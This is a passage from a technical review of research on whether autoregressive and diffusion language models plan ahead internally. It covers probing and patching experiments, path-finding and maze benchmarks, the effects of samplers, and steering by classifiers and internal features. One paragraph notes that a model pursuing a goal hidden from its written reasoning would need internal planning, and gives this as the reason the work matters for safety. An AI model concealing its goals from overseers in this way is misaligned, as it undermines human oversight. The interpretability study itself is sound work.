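In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on the activations at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average. These probes did far better than similar probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the largest model of each family, probes also predicted the rhyme better from the line break than from the first word of the new line.

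To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran each model on pairs of opening lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied the activations in every layer.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
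|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the rhyme at the line break. The other 13 models each scored between 0% and 7%. In most of them, copying at the last word had a strong effect, so they apparently kept going back to that word for the rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, copying a single layer at the line break switched the rhyme 63% of the time. Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, and five of them accounted for about 90% of this effect. These five heads, around layer 30 of 62, carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

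The experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the single-layer result varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for this variation to explain. The test also measured only the rhyme itself, not whether the words leading up to it prepared for it, so even Gemma-3-27B has met only the condition for forward planning.

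All 14 models are autoregressive, yet one of them handles rhymes quite differently from the rest. So a similar difference between one diffusion model and one autoregressive model would be weak evidence about the effect of their training objectives.

### Plans in code and the effect of fine-tuning

Computer programs are a useful test of planning because a wrong early choice can make the whole program fail. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. They counted a feature as a plan if it promoted a later token and if suppressing it removed that token and changed both the next token and the text in between. By this test, the model planned on 13 tasks and improvised on 11. The results for the other 36 were unclear.

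In one task, the model had to write a program that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. A feature for "sort" was active just before the model wrote the variable "digits", and the model then sorted the list. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with a different variable, never sorted the digits and produced a program that failed.

The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often had plans too, but they were sometimes wrong. In the digits task, it planned to write "max" instead of "sort". In another task, it had features for both a correct and an incorrect formula, and it answered correctly when the features for the incorrect formula were suppressed. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves planning rather than creating it.

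The examples support this conclusion, but the success rates exaggerate the difference between the two models. The comparison included only tasks that the tuned model had solved, so the tuned model was bound to score 100%, while the base model could fail.

Their test can also produce false positives, because suppressing a feature strongly enough may change the later text even if the feature isn't a plan. In a task about the nth tetrahedral number, the earliest feature they counted as a plan for a "2" in the formula was active at the word "find" in the instructions. At that word, an autoregressive model has not yet read what it must find, so the feature can't be a plan for that formula.

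*Internal Planning in Language Models*, an ICLR 2026 paper, studies planning in artificial grammars, path-finding tasks and ordinary text. The researchers compressed models' activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared with other parts of the computation and with the output. How far ahead the models planned depended on the task, and predictions drew most on recent computation. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't write, much as Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit". But shared information meets only the weaker standard of evidence, because it doesn't show that the model uses the information it keeps.

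### Does diffusion training change the internals?

Two studies have compared how internal computation is organised in diffusion and autoregressive models, although neither looked for plans. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much activations changed from one layer to the next and from one token to the next. It compared LLaDA, a native diffusion model, with the autoregressive Qwen2.5 and with Dream-7B, a diffusion model converted from Qwen2.5.

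In LLaDA, the early layers changed the activations very little, and neighbouring tokens had similar activations. Most of the change happened in the later layers. In Qwen2.5, the activations differed considerably from token to token at every depth. Dream closely resembled Qwen2.5, even though Dream was trained with diffusion.

The researchers then removed the layers that seemed to contribute least, without removing any two adjacent layers, and tested the models again. The table shows how many problems each model solved on MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks.

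| Layers removed | LLaDA | Dream-7B | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 75% | 63% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 39% |
| 4 | 56% | 28% | 17% |
| 6 | 52% | 9% | 12% |

LLaDA lost very little ability, while Qwen2.5 and Dream lost most of theirs. The comparison is less reliable on mathematics, because Qwen2.5 solved only 21% of a set of school problems even with all its layers in place. Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights, solved 80%, so the test conditions probably put Qwen2.5 at a disadvantage.

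Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's robustness to its diffusion objective. This is plausible, but LLaDA also differs from Qwen2.5 in its data, number of layers and other aspects of training, and it is the only native diffusion model in the comparison. The evidence on converting autoregressive models to diffusion is stronger, because Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights. Dream's internal organisation still looks autoregressive, which is another reason not to treat converted models as examples of what diffusion training produces from scratch.

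Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that conversion does change a model's computation, but how much depends on the task. They compared Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA, on four tasks:

- Names: work out which person in a short story receives something.
- Years: give a year later than the one in the prompt.
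- Countdown: combine several numbers to reach a target.
- Infilling: write a missing phrase in the middle of a text.

A model can do the names and years tasks by reading from left to right. In Countdown, early choices have to suit the final target, and in infilling, the missing words have to fit the text on both sides.

For each task and model, the researchers estimated how much each connection between the model's parts contributed to the answer, and kept the 1,000 most important. The table shows the average layer of this computation, weighted by importance, before and after conversion.

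| Task | Qwen2.5 → Dream | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Years | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

On Countdown and infilling, the important computation moved to much earlier layers in both pairs. The shift was smaller on the years task, and on the names task the computation moved slightly later. Disabling the early-layer parts the researchers identified reduced accuracy on Countdown more than disabling random or late-layer parts, so the early parts helped the models solve the task.

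The overlap between connections was less consistent. Qwen2.5 and Dream shared about 320 of their 1,000 most important connections on the names task and only about 16 on Countdown, but they shared about 370 on infilling, more than on either of those tasks. A model can apparently keep many of its old connections while moving much of the important computation to earlier layers.

These results are compatible with those of Goel and colleagues, because a converted model's activations can change from layer to layer much as before even if different connections now determine the answer to a particular problem.

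The shift on Countdown does not establish that Dream plans better, even though Dream solved 48% of these problems and Qwen2.5 only 24%. Kong and colleagues analysed only problems that both models in a pair had solved, which for Countdown was about a fifth of the total. Their analysis therefore leaves out the problems that only Dream could solve, where any new planning ability would matter most. They also don't attribute the shift to diffusion alone, because conversion changes more than the objective.

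Plans may be harder to find in diffusion models with current methods. Kong and colleagues found that the autoregressive models often relied on a few specialised parts, such as one that strongly promoted a particular digit. In the diffusion models, more parts contributed, and each promoted particular digits less strongly. Looking for a single "accountant" or "rabbit" feature might therefore miss a plan spread across many parts.

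The definition of latent planning would also need to change for diffusion models. An autoregressive model has to keep "accountant" in its activations while it writes "an". A diffusion model can write "accountant" first and then fill in a matching article, if its sampler uses that order. The plan is then part of the visible text.

### Look-ahead without a goal

A model that plans a rhyme is goal-directed in a narrow sense, because it uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome. But that outcome is a word in the text, and representing it early helps the model predict the words before it. This planning doesn't require the model to have a goal about whether anyone reads the poem or what happens afterwards.

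One way to tell a goal from a prediction is to introduce an obstacle. Someone who wants a particular outcome will usually look for another way to reach it, while a predictor should continue from the text as it stands. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test by forcing models to continue after the wrong word. After the wrong article, even the most persistent models wrote the expected noun only 30% to 40% of the time.

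In the dog problems, when several dogs remained but the researchers had inserted "is", the larger models tended to write "1", which was grammatical but wrong, while smaller models gave the correct number and left the grammar wrong. So the models that were better at planning more often gave a wrong answer to fit the text. This fits the view that their plans serve prediction, though a model would have little reason to pursue a particular outcome in a sentence about dogs.

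A test proposed in the 2022 discussion would check more directly whether a model has a goal beyond accurate prediction. Suppose a strange symbol follows a common word once in 10,000 times, and a long string of the letter "a" always follows the symbol. A model that steered towards predictable text would write the symbol far more often than that, even though this would make its prediction at that point less accurate. Choosing "an" before "accountant" doesn't reduce accuracy in this way.

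Latent planning matters for safety because a model that pursued a goal without revealing it in its written reasoning would need to plan internally. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the ability grew with model size, so the results may not hold for more capable models.

Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why pretraining may give models little practice at planning. Under teacher forcing, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. The same applies to the other self-supervised objectives. In on-policy training, the model does have to continue from its own mistakes, and they expect this to put more pressure on models to plan.

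## Path-finding tests of the objectives, and the part played by the sampler

Teacher forcing gives a model no practice with its own mistakes, and on some tasks it also reveals so much of the answer that the model never learns to plan. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a small path-finding puzzle, and other researchers have since used the puzzle to compare training objectives.

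### A path with one hard choice

The puzzle, known as the path-star task, uses a graph with a centre and d arms of equal length. The model receives the centre, a goal at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the graph's connections, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal. The nodes are numbered differently in every puzzle, so the model has to learn a method that works on any numbering.

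Here is a small graph with three arms:

- 5 → 8 → 2 → 6
- 5 → 3 → 9 → 1
- 5 → 7 → 4 → 0

If the goal is 1, the answer is 5, 3, 9, 1. The first node is a copy of the centre, which leaves three predictions to learn under teacher forcing:

| Node to predict | Answer revealed so far | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Trace the arm back from 1 to 9 to 3, because three connections leave 5 |
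| 9 | 5, 3 | Find the only connection that starts at 3 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 9 | Find the only connection that starts at 9 |

The model can make the last two predictions without knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model learns the cheat quickly, and after that it can learn to plan only from the first choice. If it guesses the first choice, it gets the whole path right one time in three.

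A model that traced the arm would avoid the loss of log 3, about 1.1, that guessing incurs on the first choice, so the autoregressive loss favours planning here. But training may not find this solution. Tracing takes several steps, and one wrong step makes the final choice no better than a guess, so a partly correct method brings almost no improvement. If a network had ten candidate operations for each step, it would have to search 100 combinations to trace two steps and 10 billion to trace ten. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove an exponential result of this kind under simplifying assumptions.

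The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 puzzles until the models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, accuracy stayed near 1/d, the rate for guessing. GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text, did no better. They also gave the models a randomly chosen first node and let them continue. On most graphs, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

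In the path-star task, the model never learns to predict the first step, which determines the path it takes. This failure differs from the more familiar criticism of autoregressive models, that small errors accumulate. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of tokens has an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens, but it has still learned to predict accurately, and a program that checked its work could correct its mistakes.

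### Two ways to remove the shortcut

One remedy is to write the answer backwards, as 1, 9, 3, 5. Each node then follows from the one before by a single connection, and ordinary next-token training works well, even for models trained from scratch. The networks could evidently learn the solution, but the combination of teacher forcing and the order of the answer had prevented them from doing so.

The other remedy is to predict several tokens at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the revealed part of the answer with meaningless placeholders, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. In the example, 9 is now easier to find than 3, because only one connection ends at 1. A model that can find 9 needs only one more step to find 3. Accuracy did rise first on the later nodes. On some of the easier graphs, the models then solved new puzzles, including the first choice. In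 most cases, though, the task became so hard that the models could not even fit the training examples.

### How diffusion models solve it

Later work, including *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), re-examined the failure and found that autoregressive models can learn the task. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models with nearly the same transformer, and both kinds could reach near-perfect accuracy. The researchers used up to 50 million puzzles, each only once, and applied the loss to both the graph description and the path. When they applied it only to the path, the autoregressive models did not converge even with all 50 million puzzles.

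The diffusion models needed far fewer examples, and the gap widened as the graphs grew. On one graph with two arms and ten-node paths, the autoregressive model had not converged by the 50-million limit. Larger models of both kinds generally learned faster, but the gap remained.

The diffusion models did better because they consistently filled in the path from the goal back to the centre. In the small example, such a model fills in 1, then 9, then 3, and each step requires only one connection. Its training loss includes predicting 3 when 9 is already visible, which the autoregressive loss leaves out. The model can therefore produce the right first node without having to choose it before the later nodes are visible.

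Trainin and colleagues tested this explanation with three variants of the task. In one, the answer ran backwards from the goal, and in another, the model received the first choice as a hint. In both, autoregressive models no longer had to look far ahead, and the two kinds of model needed similar numbers of examples. In the third, the model had to give only the first choice. Diffusion models therefore lost the advantage of filling in later nodes first, and the two kinds again needed similar numbers of examples.

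The researchers conclude that the diffusion models found an efficient shortcut and did not learn to look ahead. That may be a little harsh, since working backwards from a goal is a good way to plan. But the results on the variant with only the first choice are strong evidence that diffusion training did not make the models better at foreseeing where a choice leads.

The shortcut also depends on the sampler. On paths of 20 nodes, the diffusion model got 99.6% of nodes right when it filled in two at a time, 76% when it filled in four and 36% when it filled in eight. When Trainin and colleagues divided a ten-node path into two blocks, the model filled in the first block forwards and the second mostly backwards. In long texts, diffusion models can therefore work back from a goal only within the current block.

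### Mazes without backward decoding

*Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* tests the objectives without the advantage of order. Nolte and his co-workers at Meta compared next-token training with MLM-U, which hides a random share of the tokens, as masked diffusion does. They trained 8-million-parameter models on 100,000 mazes of each size. Each maze has only one route from start to goal that doesn't double back. The table shows how often each model wrote the whole route correctly in new mazes.

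| Maze size | Next-token training | MLM-U |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 × 10 | 45.2% | 100% |
| 15 × 15 | 24.4% | 100% |
| 20 × 20 | 20.6% | 100% |
| 30 × 30 | 18.8% | 93.8% |

Both models generated the route from start to goal one token at a time, always taking the most likely token. The MLM-U model therefore had to commit to its first move before generating any of the rest of the route, so its advantage must come from training. This is the best evidence that the objective itself can improve planning.

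One weakness of the comparison is that the MLM-U models had separate networks for reading and writing, while the next-token models used a single network. This probably did not disadvantage next-token training, because the researchers chose the single network after finding that it worked better for that objective.

The repeated data are a greater concern. Training went through the same mazes up to 3,000 times. Next-token training repeats the same predictions on every pass, whereas MLM-U masks different tokens each time. Some of the benefit may come from more varied training on each maze rather than from anything specific to planning. Trainin and colleagues avoided this problem by never repeating a puzzle, but their diffusion models could work backwards. Neither experiment used both fresh data and forward generation.

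A second set of mazes, with randomly placed walls, gave a similar result. On 30 × 30 grids, the maze study's 8-million-parameter MLM-U model scored 85.5%, while a 15-million-parameter next-token model scored 13.3%. A 175-million-parameter next-token model reached 70.2% after also training on records of a search algorithm's steps. The next-token results come from an earlier study, so this comparison is less controlled.

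### Are the puzzles tilted towards diffusion?

One objection is that the path-star task has a shortcut that many real problems lack. Each arm has exactly one way back to the centre, and a model that can write in any order will naturally use it.

Trainin and colleagues tried a graph with junctions near both ends of the path, but they also gave the model a node in the middle. The diffusion model started there and worked outwards in both directions. This shows that the model can adapt its order to the puzzle, although the puzzle still had an easy place to start. The researchers acknowledge that diffusion may have no advantage when every direction is equally ambiguous.

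The maze results are less open to this objection. Side passages branch off the route whichever end you start from, and the models had to write the route forwards anyway. But both tests provide a complete map, a stated goal and a single correct answer. An agent booking a trip or repairing a program often has to act before it knows what it will find, so it can't fill in the last step first.

Evidence from full-size models is mixed. Trainin and colleagues compared two diffusion models, Dream and DiffusionGemma, with three autoregressive ones. The diffusion models did better on Sudoku and Countdown. On planning a trip between cities, which is closer to everyday use, Dream was competitive but DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others, largely because the scoring program could not read its answers. The models also differ in data and fine-tuning. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language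 Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that diffusion models often lag behind autoregressive ones on reasoning in ordinary language, and suggests that the gap depends on how well each model's built-in biases suit the task.

### Changing the loss and the sampler separately

The study that most cleanly separates the objective from the sampler examined writing rather than planning. *Differences in Text Generated by Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) first compared ten existing models of each kind. On average, the diffusion models' text had lower entropy (more predictable wording), greater coherence (neighbouring sentences were closer in meaning) and greater diversity (texts differed more from one another).

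To find the causes, the researchers trained models of 120 million parameters with eight losses that changed the autoregressive loss into the masked diffusion loss piece by piece. The changes were hiding words in the input, scoring only the hidden words, adding the 1/t weighting, and letting the model use context from both sides of a gap. Every model then generated its output from left to right, and the researchers compared the models at points where they predicted the next token equally well.

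Letting the model see text on both sides during training accounted for nearly all the increase in coherence and diversity. Entropy was about the same for all eight losses. So seeing later text in training can change what a model writes, even when it writes from left to right, which fits the maze results. But the models were small, and neither coherence nor diversity is a test of planning.

Zhang and colleagues then kept the diffusion models' weights fixed and changed only the sampler. Entropy fell when the sampler used low-confidence remasking, which keeps the most probable of the words drawn. In the earlier two-word example, this method produced A 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, even though the model's predictions were perfect.

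The researchers found a simple correction, in which the sampler chooses a gap as before but then draws a new word for it, so an unlikely word no longer reduces its own chance of being kept. In the two-word example, this brings A back to 50%. In the experiments, it restored entropy to about the level of left-to-right writing.

### Why diffusion models drift towards left-to-right order

A diffusion model can fill gaps in any order, but in practice it often fills them roughly from left to right. *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that researchers measure this tendency by how often the sampler picks one of the leftmost remaining gaps. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that the score depends on a setting the researcher chooses, and that studies often confuse the order in which gaps are filled with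 the number of tokens filled per step.

*From Interface to Inference* (2026) found that diffusion models writing programs used nearly the same algorithms when they started with the gaps they could fill most confidently as when the researchers forced them to write from left to right. The sampler ranks each gap separately, and a word that directly follows existing text is usually easy to predict. The parts of an overall design are scattered through the program, so each looks uncertain on its own and the sampler fills it later.

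The training data contribute too. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) finds that in both web text and worked mathematical solutions, later text depends strongly on earlier text, and that this dependence grows from step to step in the solutions. Left-to-right order is also often a sensible choice. *Accelerating Diffusion LLMs via Adaptive Parallel Decoding* (2025) reports that this order gave diffusion models good results on most tasks and the best results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

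Filling the easiest gaps first therefore makes a diffusion model work backwards on a path-star graph and forwards on prose. Diffusion training allows both directions, but the data and the sampler determine which one the model uses.

### When the easiest gap is the wrong place to start

In the sum 1463 + 5538 = 7001, the first digit of the answer is 7, although 1 + 5 = 6, because the last column produces a carry that passes through two columns that each add up to 9. Carries rarely travel far in ordinary sums, so a model that uses only a few columns will usually be right and can become confident even when it is wrong.

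Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, tested LLaDA's base model on 200 sums in which a carry had to pass through 28 columns. The model got 8.5% of the sums wrong when the sampler filled in the digits with the highest model confidence first, and none wrong when it filled them in from right to left. Many of the errors were off by one, in a digit the model had filled in while much of the carry chain was still blank.

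In one sense, the better order only reveals an ability the model already had, since the model still calculates every digit. But the researchers chose that order because they know how addition works, so part of the plan came from outside the model. A user who knew no method for the task could not provide the same help.

No single order of filling in the answer was best in every test. Kim and No also trained small models on mazes. Filling in dead ends first raised accuracy from 93% to 100% on mazes with the longest corridors, but lowered it on some mazes with shorter corridors, for example from 99% to 94%. On Sudoku, filling in the cell with the highest-confidence prediction worked better than a random order.

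Changing the training to suit the sampler could reduce accuracy. One method, PUMA, trains the model on the partly filled answers that a confidence-first sampler would produce. On small addition models, it raised the error rate for the longest carry chains from 0.8% to 9.2%. The model still solved every sum in right-to-left order, so the ability was intact but harder to use. Another method, PAPL, gives more weight to tokens that are already easy for the model to predict. That model solved only about 3% of the same sums in either order, because the training had prevented it from learning the ability. These effects also depended on the task. On Sudoku, PUMA raised the share of blank cells filled correctly from 63% to 75%.

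### Skipping the points where reasoning branches

The sampler also affects how many different solutions a model finds. Researchers measure this with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time scores 30% with one attempt but 97% with ten.

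In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared left-to-right order with a flexible order, low-confidence remasking, in three diffusion models, including LLaDA and Dream. The flexible order was often as good or better when the models had one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts they solved more problems in left-to-right order. On one set of programming problems, after 1,024 attempts at each, LLaDA had solved 21.3% only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in the flexible order.

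They trace the difference to words such as "Therefore" and "Since", where an argument could go in several directions. The flexible sampler tends to skip these words, write easier text further on, and then return to fill in a connecting word that fits, by which point little choice remains. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised model. The sampler produces the conclusion first because that text is easy to predict, although fitting an argument to a conclusion already written can look goal-directed.

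*Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) attributes the problem to the remasking rule rather than the flexible order. When predictions are consistent, order alone doesn't change the distribution of texts, but low-confidence remasking does, because which words it keeps depends on what the words are. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues find that low-confidence remasking improves single attempts but limits the gains from repeated ones.

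This objection is convincing because Zhang and colleagues restored entropy by correcting the remasking rule, without forcing the model to write from left to right. Ni and colleagues found that Pass@k fell steadily as they let the sampler choose from larger blocks, but larger blocks also give the remasking rule more words to select from. The order of writing may still have some effect of its own, since the predictions of real diffusion models are not fully consistent.

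### How much of the planning comes from the loss

The loss determines which predictions a model is trained to make, and this can greatly affect what it learns from a given set of examples. The maze results suggest that training a model to fill gaps throughout a route can make it much better at predicting the correct first move, even when it generates the route from start to finish.

Little of this benefit seems to require diffusion. Models trained on next-token prediction can solve the path-star task when the answer is written in reverse, and in the earlier Sudoku and Zebra experiments, autoregressive models largely caught up with diffusion models when given an extra loss for predicting several tokens ahead. The two objectives can also work together. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) trains one model first on next-token prediction and then on both losses. Its rationale is that next-token prediction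 already teaches some implicit planning and that diffusion makes more of it available.

The objective therefore probably has more effect on how much data a model needs to learn a kind of planning than on whether the model can learn it. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so they may learn common kinds of planning under any of these objectives. We expect the choice of objective to matter most for kinds of planning that are rare in the training data.

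## Steering a model by conditioning it on a goal

A user can give a model a goal by fixing part of the result in advance, which researchers call conditioning. For example, the user supplies the last line of a story or the final score of a game, and the model predicts what usually goes with it. Conditioning leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it directly tests how steerable the model is. The training objective determines which parts of the result a user can fix.

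### What each objective lets a user fix

An autoregressive model continues the text it is given. The prompt can describe an ending, such as "write a story that ends in a storm", but the model processes this description like any other preceding text. A base model follows it to the extent that such requests came before such stories in its training data.

A user can fix words at any position in a masked diffusion model's output, including the last, and the model fills in the rest. T5 and BERT can also use text on both sides of a gap, but BERT has no good procedure for writing a long passage. In a block diffusion model, a fixed ending can affect only the earlier words in its own block.

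An autoregressive model does contain the information needed to write towards a fixed ending. By Bayes' rule:

p(middle | beginning, ending) ∝ p(middle | beginning) × p(ending | beginning, middle)

The model can calculate both factors for any given middle, but it has no direct way to sample a middle in proportion to their product. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token middles, too many to score one by one.

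Developers can avoid this problem by changing the order of the training text. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) compares a small diffusion model trained on 98,000 five-sentence stories with an autoregressive model trained on stories rearranged so that the ending came before the middle. Each model had to write a sentence connecting two others, such as one in which a dog loves tennis balls and one in which it has hidden them all. Human judges gave the diffusion model 0.37 and the autoregressive model 0.39, which was not a significant difference. Two earlier methods for steering an ordinary left-to-right model towards an ending did much worse on automatic measures.

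Results are similar for larger models. *Reducing Pretraining-Generation Mismatch in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) lists scores on a test of filling gaps in computer programs. The autoregressive models Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B scored 78.7 and 75.1, while the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA scored 77.5 and 75.1. These models differ in their training data, so small differences in score mean little. Diffusion models can fill gaps without any special preparation, but autoregressive models can match their performance.

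### Guidance by a classifier

Some goals are properties of a text rather than pieces of text. A user may want a sentence of exactly 14 words, or a review that mentions Japanese food. For such goals, developers can train a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text has the property. Classifier guidance uses this estimate to adjust the text as the diffusion model generates it.

Diffusion-LM, the model that Li and colleagues built, represents words as vectors and starts from random noise. If xₜ stands for the noisy vectors with t steps left, the direction in which to move them at each step is:

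∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) + ∇ log p(c | xₜ₋₁)

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to xₜ₋₁. The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model and keeps the text fluent. The second comes from the classifier and pushes the text towards the condition. Li and colleagues made three such moves at each of 200 steps and added a setting that balances fluency against control. Because the classifier reads a rough version of the whole sentence from the start, later moves can still correct an early mistake.

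They compared this with FUDGE, a method for autoregressive models. At each token, FUDGE uses a classifier to estimate whether the finished sentence will meet the condition and raises or lowers the probabilities of the candidate tokens accordingly. Both models had learned from 50,000 restaurant reviews. The table also includes GPT-2 fine-tuned separately for each kind of condition. Scores are percentages.

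| Condition | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a given fact | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Follow a sequence of word classes, such as noun or verb | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Match a full grammatical structure | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| Put a given type of phrase at a given place | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Have a given length | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Diffusion-LM's lead over FUDGE was smallest on facts, which can go almost anywhere in a sentence, and much larger on conditions that depend on the whole sentence. When the researchers asked for both a given fact and a given grammatical structure, Diffusion-LM scored 69.8 on the fact and 74.8 on the structure, while FUDGE scored 61.7 and 15.4. However, Diffusion-LM's sentences were less fluent.

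Diffusion-LM also predicted text less well than an equivalent autoregressive model, with a loss of 2.28 on the reviews compared with 1.77. A less capable model can therefore be easier to steer. But Diffusion-LM had only 80 million parameters, and the fine-tuned GPT-2 did about as well or better on three of the five conditions.

### Guidance for models that work with tokens

Most large diffusion language models now work with tokens rather than noisy vectors, and a token can't move a little in the direction of a gradient. Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, change the probabilities of the tokens instead:

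Classifier guidance: p_γ(token) ∝ p(token | context) × p(c | token, context)^γ

The number γ sets the strength of the guidance. A related method does without a classifier. Developers train one model both with and without a label for the condition, and then exaggerate the difference between its two predictions:

Classifier-free guidance: p_γ(token) ∝ p(token | context, c)^γ × p(token | context)^(1−γ)

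Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the label "positive review" raises the probability of "great" from 0.3 to 0.6. At γ = 1, the probability stays at 0.6. At γ = 2, the weights are 0.6²/0.3 = 1.2 for "great" and 0.4²/0.7 = 0.23 for the other token, which normalize to a probability of 0.84 for "great". At γ = 3, it is 0.95.

This formula works for any model that predicts tokens, so Schiff and colleagues could apply it to models trained with three different objectives. They trained each model on DNA sequences of 32,768 letters from ten species, with the species as the label. They then used a separate classifier to test whether newly generated sequences resembled the requested species. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

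| Guidance strength γ | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion | Uniform diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Without extra guidance (γ = 1), the models were about equally easy to steer. Stronger guidance hurt the autoregressive model and eventually the masked one, but not the uniform one. Schiff and colleagues attribute this to uniform diffusion's ability to replace tokens it has already written, including bad ones caused by the guidance.

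Stronger guidance also made all the sequences less realistic. Another classifier could barely distinguish the uniform model's sequences from real DNA at γ = 1, scoring 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.87 at γ = 3.

The uniform model's advantage varied with the goal. When the researchers asked for molecules with many rings, 216 of the uniform model's 1,024 outputs were valid and new, compared with 78 for the autoregressive model, and the new molecules from both averaged nearly five rings. When they asked for drug-like molecules, the two models reached almost the same average score. Language may be harder for uniform diffusion than DNA, which needs a vocabulary of only 12 symbols. On news text with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the uniform model did worst, with a perplexity of 31.3, compared with 27.0 for masked diffusion and 22.3 for autoregression.

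Guidance for discrete diffusion models, which generate tokens, is still developing. *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (2026) notes that other diffusion models can combine conditions with AND, OR and NOT, but that discrete ones had lacked these operations.

### Steering by internal features

Instead of judging the text from outside, researchers can change the activations that produce it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, did this with sparse autoencoders. Like transcoders, these extra networks describe a model's activations in terms of features that ideally match recognisable concepts. To steer towards a concept, the researchers add its direction v to the activations:

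Steered activations = activations + α × m × v

Here α is the chosen strength and m adjusts the size of the change to the sample. In a diffusion model, they made this change at each of 30 generation steps. They started from neutral prompts, and the score was the increase in how strongly the text expressed the concept plus 0.3 times the relative improvement in fluency. Fluency usually got worse, which lowered the score.

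Qwen2.5, Dream's autoregressive parent, scored at most 0.15 at the six layers tested, while Dream reached 0.38 at the deepest one. Qwen2.5 did slightly better at one middle layer, with 0.14 against 0.11. LLaDA also did better than the autoregressive LLaMA-3 at a late layer, with 0.20 against 0.04.

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering a diffusion model at every step often works better than steering an autoregressive model. The repetition may explain much of the difference. The researchers tried the same range of strengths on both kinds of model, but the same strength can have a larger total effect when applied 30 times. They also trained separate autoencoders for each model, so the features were not the same. The result is good evidence that users can steer diffusion models through their features, but weaker evidence that the training objective makes this easier. Adding a concept to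 a text is also a much simpler goal than finishing a task.

### The cost of learning from the future

Training on both sides of a gap makes it easy to fix an ending, but an agent that has to act now doesn't know the ending. It needs the probability of an action given only the past, which is an average over everything that might happen next:

p(action | past) = Σ p(future | past) × p(action | past, future), summed over all possible futures

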